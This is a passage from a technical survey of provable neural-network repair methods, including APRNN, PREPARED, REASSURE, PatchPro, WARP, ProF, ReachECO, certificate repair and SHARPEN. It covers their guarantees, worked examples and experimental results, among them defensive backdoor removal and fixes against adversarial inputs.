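Tao and colleagues compared APRNN with their own implementation of decoupled repair on 100 foggy digits. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy gain on 9,000 other foggy digits, the drawdown on clean digits (both in percentage points) and the repair time.

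| Network | APRNN | Decoupled repair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 units wide | 31.5 / 1.3 / 5 s | 23.3 / 2.1 / 187 s |
| 9 layers, 100 units wide | 19.1 / 2.7 / 92 s | 9.2 / 9.6 / 11 s |
| 9 layers, 200 units wide | 24.7 / 1.4 / 372 s | 6.6 / 3.9 / 15 s |

APRNN did better on both measures every time, but the two methods repaired the same layer only in the second row. In the first row, the decoupled repair changed the input layer, which has 78,400 weights, while APRNN changed a layer with 10,000. That probably explains most of the difference in time.

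APRNN also repaired two large image classifiers, ResNet152 and VGG19, with 60 and 144 million parameters. Each repair corrected 50 images, took between half an hour and an hour, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.33 points. The decoupled method ran out of memory on both.

### Moving the borders out of a polytope

To repair a whole polytope, the decoupled method cuts it along the borders of the linear regions and checks the corners of every piece. APRNN instead moves the borders so that the polytope lies inside one linear region. It does this by requiring all the polytope's own corners to have the same activation pattern. The inputs with a given pattern form a convex set, so every point between the corners has that pattern too. The network is then affine on the polytope, so meeting the specification at the corners is enough to meet it throughout.

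Tao and colleagues illustrate this with the same network as in their three-input case,

N(x) = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(0.5x) − 0.5.

The output should lie between −0.1 and 0.1 for x from −1.5 to −0.5, and between 0 and 0.4 for x from 1.5 to 3. A repair that checks only the four endpoints leaves an output of 0.532 at x = 2, because the second unit switches on there.

APRNN therefore works in two steps. The first changes ReLU(x − 2) to ReLU(0.75x − 2.25), which is zero up to x = 3, and lowers the weight in ReLU(0.5x) to 0.333. The network is now affine on both intervals but still violates the specification. The second step changes the output weights 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.6, and the output bias to −0.2. The outputs at the four endpoints become 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the outputs inside both intervals are correct as well.

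A deeper network may need several steps of the first kind, each a separate linear program that straightens out a few more layers. The repair can therefore change weights in many layers without multiplying two unknowns. It may not be the smallest such repair, because each program starts from the weights the previous one produced.

In one test, Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of the digit 8 that a nine-layer network had misclassified and rotated each to seven angles. They required the network to classify every weighted average of the seven rotated images as an 8. The averages for each digit form a polytope with at most six dimensions, since it is spanned by seven points, although they describe it as 784-dimensional. The averages are blends of the rotated images, which differ from images at intermediate angles.

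The repair took 59 seconds and carried over to real rotations. On the same five digits turned in steps of one degree, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 99.3%, and accuracy on clean digits didn't fall. But both sets that measured generalisation contained only 8s, so a network that read too many foggy digits as 8 would also have scored well on them.

The repair of the ACAS Xu network N₂,₉ is stronger evidence. Earlier repairs had covered a few points or two-dimensional slices of its faulty region. Tao and colleagues took the five properties that apply to this network and divided their full five-dimensional input regions into 27,600 simplices, each with six corners. APRNN then took 102 seconds to find weights that make the network satisfy all five properties throughout these regions.

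This success comes with heavy restrictions on the network. Two neighbouring simplices share five corners. If a unit is on in one simplex and off in the other, the constraints for both states apply at those corners, so the unit's input must be exactly zero at all five. The repaired network must therefore either keep the same activation pattern across neighbouring simplices or bend exactly along the faces between them.

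In a smaller test on 24 five-dimensional boxes, Tao and colleagues also measured side effects. The repair took 56 seconds and corrected all 169,625 known violations outside the boxes, but it broke 1.7 million (0.6%) of the about 284 million inputs that had been correct. A decoupled repair of 1,368 points sampled from the boxes broke only 0.45% of those inputs, but it corrected only 92.6% of the known violations outside the boxes and left some violations inside them.

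### Bounding the output without listing corners

APRNN needs a list of corners, which is far too long when every pixel of an image can vary. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, avoid the list by computing upper and lower bounds on the output, as many verifiers do. In their tool, PREPARED, these bounds depend on the new weights, and the linear program chooses weights that make the bounds meet the specification.

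Suppose that an input x lies between l and u, and that w is an unknown weight. The product wx is never larger than the greater of lw and uw. A linear program can express this with an extra variable v:

v ≥ lw and v ≥ uw.

A second variable that is at most lw and at most uw gives the lower bound. Summing these variables over all the inputs and adding the bias gives bounds on the total that a unit receives.

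For the ReLU, an upper bound must be at least zero and at least the upper bound on the sum. The lower bound is harder to encode. It must be at most max(0, s), where s is the lower bound on the sum. This means "at most 0 or at most s", and a linear program cannot express the "or". PREPARED replaces max(0, s) with cs, where c is a constant between 0 and 1 that the user fixes beforehand. This is exact with c = 1 for units that are always on and with c = 0 for units that are always off.

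From the second editable layer onwards, the bounds on the incoming values are unknown. Multiplying them by unknown weights would make the problem nonlinear, so PREPARED freezes these layers' weights and changes only their biases. APRNN has the same restriction for the same reason.

A layer with 784 inputs and 100 units needs 313,800 constraints, which makes the program large but feasible. The engineer can shrink it further by freezing the early layers and editing only the last few.

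The bounds ignore that different units depend on the same input, which can make repairs much larger than necessary. In the running example, N(x) = −h₁ − h₂ + h₃, and the repaired network must satisfy −0.8 ≤ N′(x) ≤ −0.4 for x between 0.5 and 1.5. Lowering the weight into h₂ from 1 to 0.8 is enough, even in the ordinary network. PREPARED rejects this repair because it treats h₂, which now ranges from 0.4 to 1.2, and h₃, which ranges from 0 to 0.5, separately, giving output bounds of −1.2 and 0.1.

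To find what PREPARED would accept, let w₂ be the weight into h₂, t the upper bound on h₃ and d an output bias, and set the constant c for h₃ to zero. The program requires

−0.5w₂ + t + d ≤ −0.4 and −1.5w₂ + d ≥ −0.8.

Subtracting the second from the first shows that w₂ + t can be at most 0.4. The smallest solution lowers w₂ to 0.4, the weight into h₃ to 0.667 and the output bias to −0.2. Its total change is 1.133, compared with 0.2 for the repair that PREPARED rejects. Without the output bias there is no solution. A program may therefore be infeasible only because the bounds are too loose.

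Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks from the 2022 verification competition that violated one of their properties. It repaired all 423 cases, each within 45 seconds. As baselines, they ran two other methods in a loop with a verifier for up to ten minutes per case. Fine-tuning with a penalty for violations repaired 185 cases, and APRNN repaired 117.

These counts don't measure whether the repaired networks were still useful. The competition supplies no data for measuring accuracy, and a network that gives the same answer to every input satisfies many robustness properties.

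A second test, which did measure accuracy, required two image classifiers to label 50 foggy images correctly, even when every pixel changed slightly. PREPARED met this specification for all 50 images on both networks. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79.2% to 75.3% for a CIFAR-10 network with 17 million parameters, and from 28.9% to 28.2% for a TinyImageNet network with 52 million. The repairs took 88 seconds and 11 minutes, respectively.

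On CIFAR-10, two training methods designed for robustness also met the specification and took less than a minute, but they cut accuracy to about 57%. Fine-tuning with a penalty came close to PREPARED's accuracy, at 73.6%, but took 80 minutes. APRNN succeeded on only five of the 50 images.

ProGrad, a later tool by the same researchers, applies hard constraints to a network's gradients, which describe how fast its outputs change with its inputs. It changes only the network's parameters. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) suggests that such constraints could encode physical laws or safety limits for controllers, and reports tests of ProGrad on ImageNet classifiers, language models and networks that approximate a known function.

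### Adding a patch around each faulty region

Fu and Li's tool, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network that corrects the output on one linear region and fades to zero just outside it. The sum of two ReLU networks is another ReLU network, so the repaired network is continuous.

The patch has two parts. The first is an affine function p(x) that brings the output within the specification on the faulty region. The second is a support network g(x), which is 1 on the region and falls to 0 around it. For a region with a single border, where s(x) is zero on the border and positive inside, the support network is

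g(x) = ReLU(γs(x) + 1) − ReLU(γs(x)).

The number γ sets how steeply it falls. For a region with several borders, REASSURE adds up one such term per border, subtracts the number of borders minus one, and applies another ReLU. The complete patch is

ReLU(p(x) + Kg(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + Kg(x) − K),

where K is at least as large as |p(x)| at any permitted input. Where g is 1 this equals p(x), and where g is 0 it equals zero.

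In the running example, N(x) = −1 for x between 1 and 2. If the output there must lie between −0.8 and −0.4, the smallest patch is p(x) = 0.2. With K = 0.2 and γ = 10, this patch has the following effect.

| Input x | Support g | Patch | Original output | Repaired output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.95 | −0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.8 |

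A larger γ makes the strip between 0.9 and 1 narrower and the patch steeper. With γ = 1,000, the patch's slope in the strip is 200. REASSURE is guaranteed not to disturb other regions only if γ is large enough, and Fu and Li leave finding a sufficient value to future work. In practice, a continuous repair of this kind can change almost as abruptly as a decoupled one.

A linear program finds p(x) = cx + d by minimising the largest value of |p(x)| on the region. This limits the change in the output directly, unlike minimising the size of a weight change. If the region has few corners, the program can list them. For an image, the region has too many corners to list, so the program uses linear programming duality. The maximum of cx over the region Ax ≤ b is at most M exactly when there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 with Aᵀλ = c and λ·b ≤ M. The program solves for these multipliers as extra unknowns and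 doesn't need to list the corners.

Fu and Li's worked example contains a mistake. Their network has two inputs between 0 and 1, computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), and should output between 0 and 2. On the region where both units are on, they add the patch p = −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. This corrects the output at (1, 1) from 3 to 2, but at (0.2, 0.4), a corner of the same region, it lowers the output from 0 to −0.3. The patch p = 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − x₂ keeps the output between 0 and 2 at every corner, and its maximum absolute value on the region is no larger.

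A suitable p always exists for a single region with one consistent requirement, because an affine patch can turn the network's affine function into any other. Fu and Li therefore call the method complete. Tao and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not hold when two listed inputs in the same region have conflicting requirements. REASSURE then returns an incorrect network without reporting a failure. They also found that the repaired network can be wrong on the border between two faulty regions with different requirements.

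Fu and Li's experiments show very little drawdown. Removing 100 watermarks from the digit classifier of Goldberger and colleagues left its accuracy at 96.8%, whereas the smallest change to the output weights had reduced it to about 5%. In another test, they repaired up to 100 misread digits, and test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. Those digits were among the 10,000 test images, so correcting 100 of them accounts for the whole increase.

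REASSURE's corrections do not generalise. In the foggy-digit experiment, Tao and colleagues measured no gain on other foggy images and no drawdown. A lookup table storing the 100 corrected answers gave the same result in under a second, while REASSURE took between eight minutes and more than four hours. REASSURE covers the whole linear region around each image, but in 784 dimensions those regions contained none of the other test images that needed correcting.

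Patches also enlarge the network. In a three-layer digit classifier with 89,610 parameters, each patch adds 164,851 more. After REASSURE repaired 500 regions of a nine-layer classifier, the network had grown from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to process one image. The method suits small input spaces better. For a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs, a patch needed 66 parameters on average. REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions in 2.5 seconds and left accuracy almost unchanged, while decoupled repair reduced it from 97.9% to 85.6%.

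For large networks, Fu and Li attach the patch to a late layer. On a version of AlexNet, this cut the added parameters to about 500,000 per region, a thousandth of what a patch at the input would need. Such a patch covers a region of that layer's values, so it can also affect very different images that produce similar values there.

### Switching patches on and off

In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) use patches against adversarial attacks, which are slight changes made to an image to cause a classifier to fail. Their tool, PatchPro, covers a box around each listed image, in which every pixel may vary by up to r. Such a box can cross a huge number of linear regions, so a separate patch for each region is infeasible.

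PatchPro gives each box one patch network and adds its output only when the input lies in the box. Gradient descent trains the patch on a loss computed by a verifier. For each wrong class, linear bound propagation gives an upper limit on how far its score can exceed the correct class's score anywhere in the box. The loss is the sum of the positive limits, so a loss of zero proves that every input in the box is classified correctly. If training stalls, PatchPro cuts the box in two and continues on both halves. After 25 rounds it stops and returns the current result, even if it has not been proven correct.

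The switch reintroduces the discontinuity because the patch turns on abruptly at the edge of the box. The original weights are unchanged, but the repaired system is no longer an ordinary ReLU network.

PatchPro corrected all the listed attacks on three networks that classify digits, for up to 1,000 boxes and values of r up to 0.3. This took between 13 seconds and 21 minutes. Each patch here is a single layer with 7,850 parameters, so the patches for 1,000 boxes add nearly eight million parameters. In the same tests, APRNN's drawdown was at most 0.4 points on a convolutional network with r up to 0.1, but between 20 and 84 points on a small fully connected network. The side effects of a repair evidently depend as much on the network as on the method.

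For larger images, Chi and colleagues attach the patches to a late layer and estimate the range of that layer's values from sampled attacks. Samples can miss part of the range, so these repairs have no guarantee. Chi and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract provable repair in all cases "across multiple high-dimensional datasets".

Their results for images outside the boxes also need caution, because PatchPro uses the clean image to choose the patches. It assigns the image all the patches for the class that the original network predicts, and keeps them in place while an attacker alters the image. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers then resisted attacks on 93.4% and 88.3% of test images, the same as the unrepaired networks' accuracies on clean images. But a deployed system usually receives only the altered image, which the original network may put in the wrong class. Chi and colleagues suggest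 a separate detector for such cases.

They also repaired property 2 in 35 ACAS Xu networks without changing the advisory on any of the 5,000 test inputs for each network. In the same comparison, REASSURE changed the advisory for 85% of test inputs on average. Fu and Li's theorem shows that a large enough γ prevents such changes for inputs away from the repaired regions, so γ may have been too small in this comparison.

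### Guarantees, size and limits

The table includes decoupled repair for comparison.

| Method | Repaired network | What the guarantee covers | What a failure means | Added size | Limit on dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled repair | two channels, may jump | listed points or polytopes | no change to that value layer works | one extra copy of the repaired layer, if stored efficiently | two for polytopes in practice |
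| REASSURE | larger ReLU network | the linear region around each listed input, if requirements don't conflict | it may return a wrong network instead of failing | one patch per region | handles single regions of images, but cannot list all regions of a large polytope |
| APRNN | same architecture | listed points or polytopes | another pattern or layer may work | none | number of corners |
| PREPARED | same architecture | boxes and other polytopes | the bounds may be too loose | none | no list of corners, but wide boxes loosen the bounds |
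| PatchPro | original network with switched patches, may jump | boxes around listed inputs, if the patch starts at the input layer | training may have stopped too soon | one patch per box | guarantee tested with up to 784 inputs |

When APRNN fails, the engineer can choose different patterns and solve again. With PREPARED, the engineer can change the constants c instead. Each attempt is an ordinary linear program, but trying every pattern would amount to the exponential search that mixed-integer repair performs.

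## Repairing transformers, unfair classifiers and controllers

Repair by linear programming requires outputs that depend linearly on the unknown weights, and a specification that lists the acceptable outputs for each input. In a transformer, few layers have weights that affect the output linearly. Fairness rules and safety rules for controllers don't specify the right output for a particular input. Researchers have still reduced parts of these problems to linear constraints.

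### An inner layer of a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent a text as a list of vectors and mix information between them in attention layers. The mixing proportions depend on the vectors themselves, so a weight in an early attention layer has a highly nonlinear effect on the output. The final classification layer, though, is as easy to repair as in any other network.

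Hsu and colleagues write that provable repairs of transformers have focused on this final layer. They cite PRoViT, a 2024 tool by Nawas, Tao and Thakur that repairs vision transformers by combining fine-tuning with a constraint solver. They say this combination fails on language classifiers because the solver destroys the generalisation gained by fine-tuning, but they report no comparison with PRoViT.

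Their own tool, WARP, changes the layer of 768 × 768 weights just before the classification layer. All the attention layers come earlier and keep their weights, so each listed text always sends the same vector v into the repaired layer. The scores are then

W_c σ(Wv + b) + b_c,

where σ is the activation function and only W is unknown.

The scores are exactly linear in W if σ is ReLU, until a unit switches on or off, but only approximately linear if σ is tanh. For example, the tangent to tanh at a sum of −1 predicts an output of 0.08 for a sum of 1, where the true output is 0.76. Unlike a decoupled repair, WARP keeps the ordinary network, so it has to correct this error iteratively.

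In each round, WARP replaces every text's margin by its tangent at the current weights. It then minimises

(ρ/2)‖β‖² + λ(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + …),

where β is the list of changes and ρ and λ are fixed weightings. For each text to be repaired, the predicted margin plus a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0 must be at least 1. For each text whose label must stay the same, the predicted margin must be at least 0.3, with no slack. The squares make this a quadratic program, which is convex and solvable in polynomial time. To keep it small, WARP changes W only along its two main output directions, which leaves 1,536 unknown changes instead of 589,824.

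After each round, WARP computes the true network's margins on the texts to be repaired. It stops if all of them are at least 1, and otherwise draws new tangents and solves again. The guarantee for these texts comes from passing this test. The constraints alone guarantee nothing about the true network, because they apply to tangents and the slack lets individual texts miss their target. According to the abstract, the process is proven to converge, but the theorem only covers runs that stop.

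The stopping test does not cover the texts whose labels must stay the same. Hsu and colleagues checked those texts on the true network afterwards. On a sentiment task, 798 of 800 texts reached the required margin in one model and 786 of 800 in the other. The rest fell slightly short but kept their labels. On a second task, all 200 texts reached the margin in both models.

The models were DistilBERT and BERT, with about 66 and 110 million parameters. They classified sentences as positive or negative in the SST-2 task and judged whether one text follows from another in the RTE task. The texts to repair, between 47 and 108 per model and task, came from a collection of texts altered to fool classifiers. Before the repair, Hsu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the last two layers on eight examples, choosing the step at which changes to the repaired layer most affected the margins.

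Each cell in the table gives three accuracies in per cent: on the texts to be repaired, on ordinary texts, and on unseen altered texts. The adapter is a small trainable addition to the same layer.

| Model and task | WARP | Fine-tuning all layers | Fine-tuning an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 100 / 91.4 / 69.0 | 100 / 93.6 / 50.2 | 75.9 / 97.5 / 56.7 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 100 / 92.7 / 64.7 | 100 / 93.8 / 56.7 | 91.9 / 98.0 / 60.0 |
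| DistilBERT, RTE | 100 / 83.8 / 44.1 | 100 / 80.8 / 36.3 | 62.7 / 97.0 / 32.3 |
| BERT, RTE | 100 / 86.2 / 47.9 | 100 / 87.4 / 40.1 | 45.5 / 99.0 / 40.6 |

WARP took between 9 and 77 seconds and did best on unseen attacks every time, but it had large side effects. The model classified all the ordinary texts correctly just before the repair, so an accuracy of 91.4% afterwards means that the repair made it misclassify 8.6% of them. On RTE, every method's accuracy on altered texts was below the 50% expected from random guessing.

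The scores on altered texts can also be misleading because a two-class model can raise them by reversing its answers. With no protected texts, meaning none that had to keep their label, the repaired DistilBERT classified 79.5% of the altered SST-2 texts correctly, but only 0.8% of the ordinary ones. Before the repair, it classified 20.9% of the altered texts correctly, so swapping its two labels would have given 79.1%. With 2,400 protected texts instead of 800, accuracy was 95.8% on ordinary texts and 64.3% on altered ones. Keeping the model useful therefore depends largely on the protected texts.

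WARP also computes a radius within which the internal vector v can move without changing a repaired text's label, but changing a few words can move v much further. For DistilBERT on SST-2, only five of the 1,207 altered texts had vectors within 20 times the radius of a repaired text's vector.

### Equal decisions for similar people

Individual fairness requires a network to make the same decision for people who differ only in protected attributes, such as gender, race or age. If a score of zero or more means "yes", either everyone in a group of such people must score at least zero, or everyone must score below zero.

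*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* introduces ProF, a tool that guarantees a single decision for everyone in a group, for the groups around 100 listed people. ProF bounds the values that can reach the last layer for anyone in a group. It then finds the smallest change to the last layer's weights and bias, measured in the L1 norm, that gives each group a single decision. A 0/1 variable for each group selects "yes" or "no", so the problem is a mixed-integer program. The number of these variables depends on the number of listed people, not on the size of the network.

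As with PREPARED, loose bounds force unnecessarily large changes. The paper illustrates this with the network

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂.

Here x₁ is a protected attribute between 0 and 8, and x₂ may vary between −1 and 1 within the group. The input (4, 0) scores 0.2, but (8, 1) scores −0.6, so the network is unfair. The smallest repair shrinks the two output weights until no one in the group scores below zero. The reduction needed depends on how large h₁ and h₂ can be on the same input. Each can reach 14, but h₁ does so at x₂ = 1 and h₂ at x₂ = −1.

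| Description of the possible values | Largest h₁ + h₂ | Total weight change needed |
|---|---|---|
| A separate range for each unit | 28 | 0.129 |
| Linear bounds in terms of x₁ and x₂ | 19.6 | 0.098 |
| The exact set | 16 | 0.075 |

ProF uses the linear bounds and, like REASSURE, encodes them with linear programming duality.

In a real network, even linear bounds can be very wide, both because they become looser with each layer and because the protected attributes actually affect the values. The last layer can then give the group a single decision only if its output barely depends on its inputs. Setting all its weights to zero always works, since everyone then gets the same score, but it makes the classifier useless.

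ProF therefore first changes the earlier layers, using 200 steps of gradient descent to narrow the bounds while keeping the classification error low on 100 to 500 training examples. It then computes new bounds for the changed layers. The guarantee depends on these new bounds, not on the gradient descent. The change to the last layer is minimal only given the changed earlier layers.

The experiments tested nine combinations of a dataset and a protected attribute, using four datasets on income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. On average, 9.2% of the listed people belonged to a group with mixed decisions before the repair, and none did afterwards. Across the full datasets, the share of people for whom a similar person would get a different decision fell from 10.6% to 0.43%. GRFT, a retraining method that brings the outputs for similar people closer together, reduced it to 3.0%. ProF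 lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average and took 18 seconds, compared with 3.3 points and about one second for GRFT. With two protected attributes at once, ProF reduced the share from 26.3% to 1.9% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

On the German Credit dataset, the tests found no unfair decisions after the repair, and accuracy was 69.67% for both the gender and age repairs. These results may be less impressive than they look, because about 70% of people in the dataset are good credit risks, so a network that approved everyone would score about the same. The paper does not report how many people the repaired networks approve.

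### Controllers and their trajectories

A controller's action changes the next input it receives. A car can be going too fast to stop while it is still some distance from an obstacle, so the action that caused a crash may come many steps before it. Anyone repairing the controller must first work out which actions were wrong.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) obtain this information from a failed verification. Their tool, ReachECO, repairs controllers made of logic circuits. Such a controller divides the possible states into finitely many boxes, called cells, and takes the same action throughout each cell. ReachECO can therefore repair it by assigning new actions to some cells, without solving for any weights.

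ReachECO starts with a set of initial states and computes, for each step, a region that contains every state the system could reach. If a region includes an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for another action at the preceding step. If no action there is safe, it goes back one more step and looks for an action after which the system can stay safe for two steps, and so on. A cell can have only one action, so a constraint solver combines the requirements from different failures and tries to stay close to the original controller. ReachECO then verifies the affected steps again.

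Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO certifies is safe from every initial state if the equations for the system's motion are correct. The search always ends because there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps, whereas the loop that alternates between repairing weights and verifying a network may not. ReachECO can still miss an existing repair if its estimate of the reachable states is too rough or it does not try the right actions.

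In a cruise-control task, a car had to avoid hitting a slower car ahead. ReachECO repaired all five controllers in 19 seconds on average, changing 12.6% of the cells. When it was also given the states that make a crash unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2%. With the same information, alternating fine-tuning and verification took 25 seconds and changed 96.9%. A REASSURE patch on a ReLU controller changed 1.2%, but that controller was safer to begin with, and the verifier could not check the patched network.

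A simulated docking task required ReachECO to follow the reachable states for more than 850 steps. One of the three controllers needed no repair. Another had been safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs from the initial region. ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total, in just over an hour. In a third task, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. These changes may have removed a rare danger, or they may have been needed only because the estimate of the reachable states was too cautious.

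### Repairing the proof of safety

A barrier certificate proves that a system is safe without following whole trajectories. It is a function B of the state that is at most zero in every initial state and positive in every unsafe state. If the system moves from x to x′ in one step, the certificate must also satisfy

B(x′) ≤ λB(x), with λ between 0 and 1.

If B(x) is at most zero, then B(x′) is too. The system therefore never reaches a state where B is positive, so it never reaches an unsafe one.

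Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, deal with obstacles that appear after a controller is already in use. Their certificate is itself a neural network. When an obstacle appears, they draw a box around it and build a new certificate for the box only, keeping the old one everywhere else. The new certificate reuses the old network's hidden layers and has new weights w in the last layer:

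B(x) = w·φ(x).

Here φ(x) is the list of values that reach the last layer. (The full method first rescales the new box to match the region where the old certificate applied.)

If the controller is fixed, each state x has a known successor x′. The conditions on B are then linear in w, for the same reason that the output layer is easy to repair in any network. They have to hold at infinitely many states, so Lv and colleagues check them on a grid and require a margin at each grid point. The margin is based on how quickly B and the system can change, so that it covers all the states between grid points. A limit on the size of w keeps B from changing too quickly.

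A linear program then minimises the total violation of these conditions. If the minimum is zero, the certificate is valid inside the box, and a separate check ensures that the old and new certificates fit together at its edge. This first stage changes the certificate but not the controller, so it can only prove that a controller is safe. If the controller would hit the obstacle, no certificate exists, and the linear program must fail.

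When that happens, the method adjusts the controller inside the box by gradient descent and solves a linear program after every adjustment. If this fails too, it retrains both the controller and the certificate inside the box. The table shows which stage succeeded for three successive obstacles on four small control problems.

| Problem | First obstacle | Second obstacle | Third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
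| B1 | controller adjusted, 68 s | linear program alone, 14 s | linear program alone, 14 s |
| B2 | controller adjusted, 50 s | controller adjusted, 54 s | linear program alone, 11 s |
| Mountain Car | retrained in the box, 322 s | linear program alone, 29 s | linear program alone, 29 s |
| Pendulum | retrained in the box, 932 s | linear program alone, 83 s | linear program alone, 86 s |

The method started from the original controller only for the first obstacle, where the linear program never succeeded. For each later obstacle, the method started from the controller and certificate it had produced for the previous one, so most of the quick successes depended on an earlier change to the controller. On Mountain Car and Pendulum, when the method started from the original certificate each time, the first two stages ran out of time for every obstacle shown.

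Retraining the whole system took 1,114 to 1,516 seconds for the first obstacle on three of the problems. It did not succeed within two hours on Pendulum or on any of the later obstacles. Lv and colleagues report that their method was 17.3 times faster on average where retraining succeeded. The speedup was about 22 times for B1 and 26 times for B2, but only 3.5 times for Mountain Car. After five obstacles, the controllers' average reward was 16.2% lower than that of the original controllers.

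They also compared the repair with a shield, a program that monitors the controller and overrides dangerous actions. Across 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, the shield took 573 seconds of computing time and 97% of the runs succeeded. The repair took 96 seconds in total, and all the runs succeeded.

The grid limits the method to systems with few state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

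### Searching without a guarantee

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, a tool that trades guarantees for flexibility. SHARPEN first looks for the units responsible for a fault, using Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a result among the players who contributed to it. Here the players are the network's units, and the result is the wrong output. Exact Shapley values would take far too long to compute, so SHARPEN approximates them with one backward pass through the network.

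It then uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for better weights for the suspicious units. The algorithm tries random changes, keeps the most successful ones and samples new changes around them. The score for each change combines the remaining fault, the loss of accuracy, the difference from normal unit activity and the size of the change. The search only needs to run the network and compute this score, so it works with any activation function and even with properties that can't be written as linear inequalities. The user has to choose how much each part of the score counts.

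One test concerned backdoors, hidden triggers that make an image classifier give an answer an attacker has chosen. On a ResNet18 classifier for traffic signs, SHARPEN reduced the attack's success rate by 99.97% on average and raised accuracy on clean images by 4.67%. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate by 98.73% and accuracy by 0.95%. SHARPEN repaired VGG16, which has about 134 million parameters in its standard ten-class form, in 181 seconds, while CARE, an older search method, took more than 39,000 seconds.

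In the backdoor tests, SHARPEN found the suspicious units by comparing the attacked network with a clean version from before the attack. An engineer who still had that version could use it instead of repairing the attacked one.

Sun and colleagues also tested images altered to make a classifier choose a particular wrong class. SHARPEN reduced the success rate of these attacks by 95.0% and 99.8% on two networks, and lowered accuracy by less than 0.7%, compared with up to 34% for APRNN. But an attack counted as successful only if the network chose the attacker's class, so an image that the repaired network put in a different wrong class counted as repaired. The test images were also made to fool the original network, and images made to fool the repaired network might succeed more often.

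### The scale reached so far

The largest networks in these experiments, and in the earlier ones on image classifiers, differ widely in size.

| Method | Largest network | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled repair | SqueezeNet, 0.7 million parameters | 752 listed images |
| PREPARED | image classifier, 52 million | 50 images, with slight changes to every pixel |
| APRNN | VGG19, 144 million | 50 listed images |
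| WARP | BERT, 110 million | 105 listed texts, checked on the true network |
| ProF | parameter counts not published | everyone similar to 100 listed people |
| ReachECO | docking controller with over 330 million cells | every trajectory from the initial region until docking |
| Certificate repair | controllers for four small problems | every control step, for the known obstacles |
| SHARPEN | VGG16, about 134 million | nothing |

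The total number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a repair was. WARP's solver handles 1,536 unknown weight changes per round, and the number would be the same in a much larger transformer if the repaired layer had the same width. ProF's last-layer program also grows with the number of values reaching that layer and the number of listed people, while the network's depth mainly affects the bounds. For the two controller methods, difficulty depends on the number of state variables and, for ReachECO, on how many steps back the search must go.
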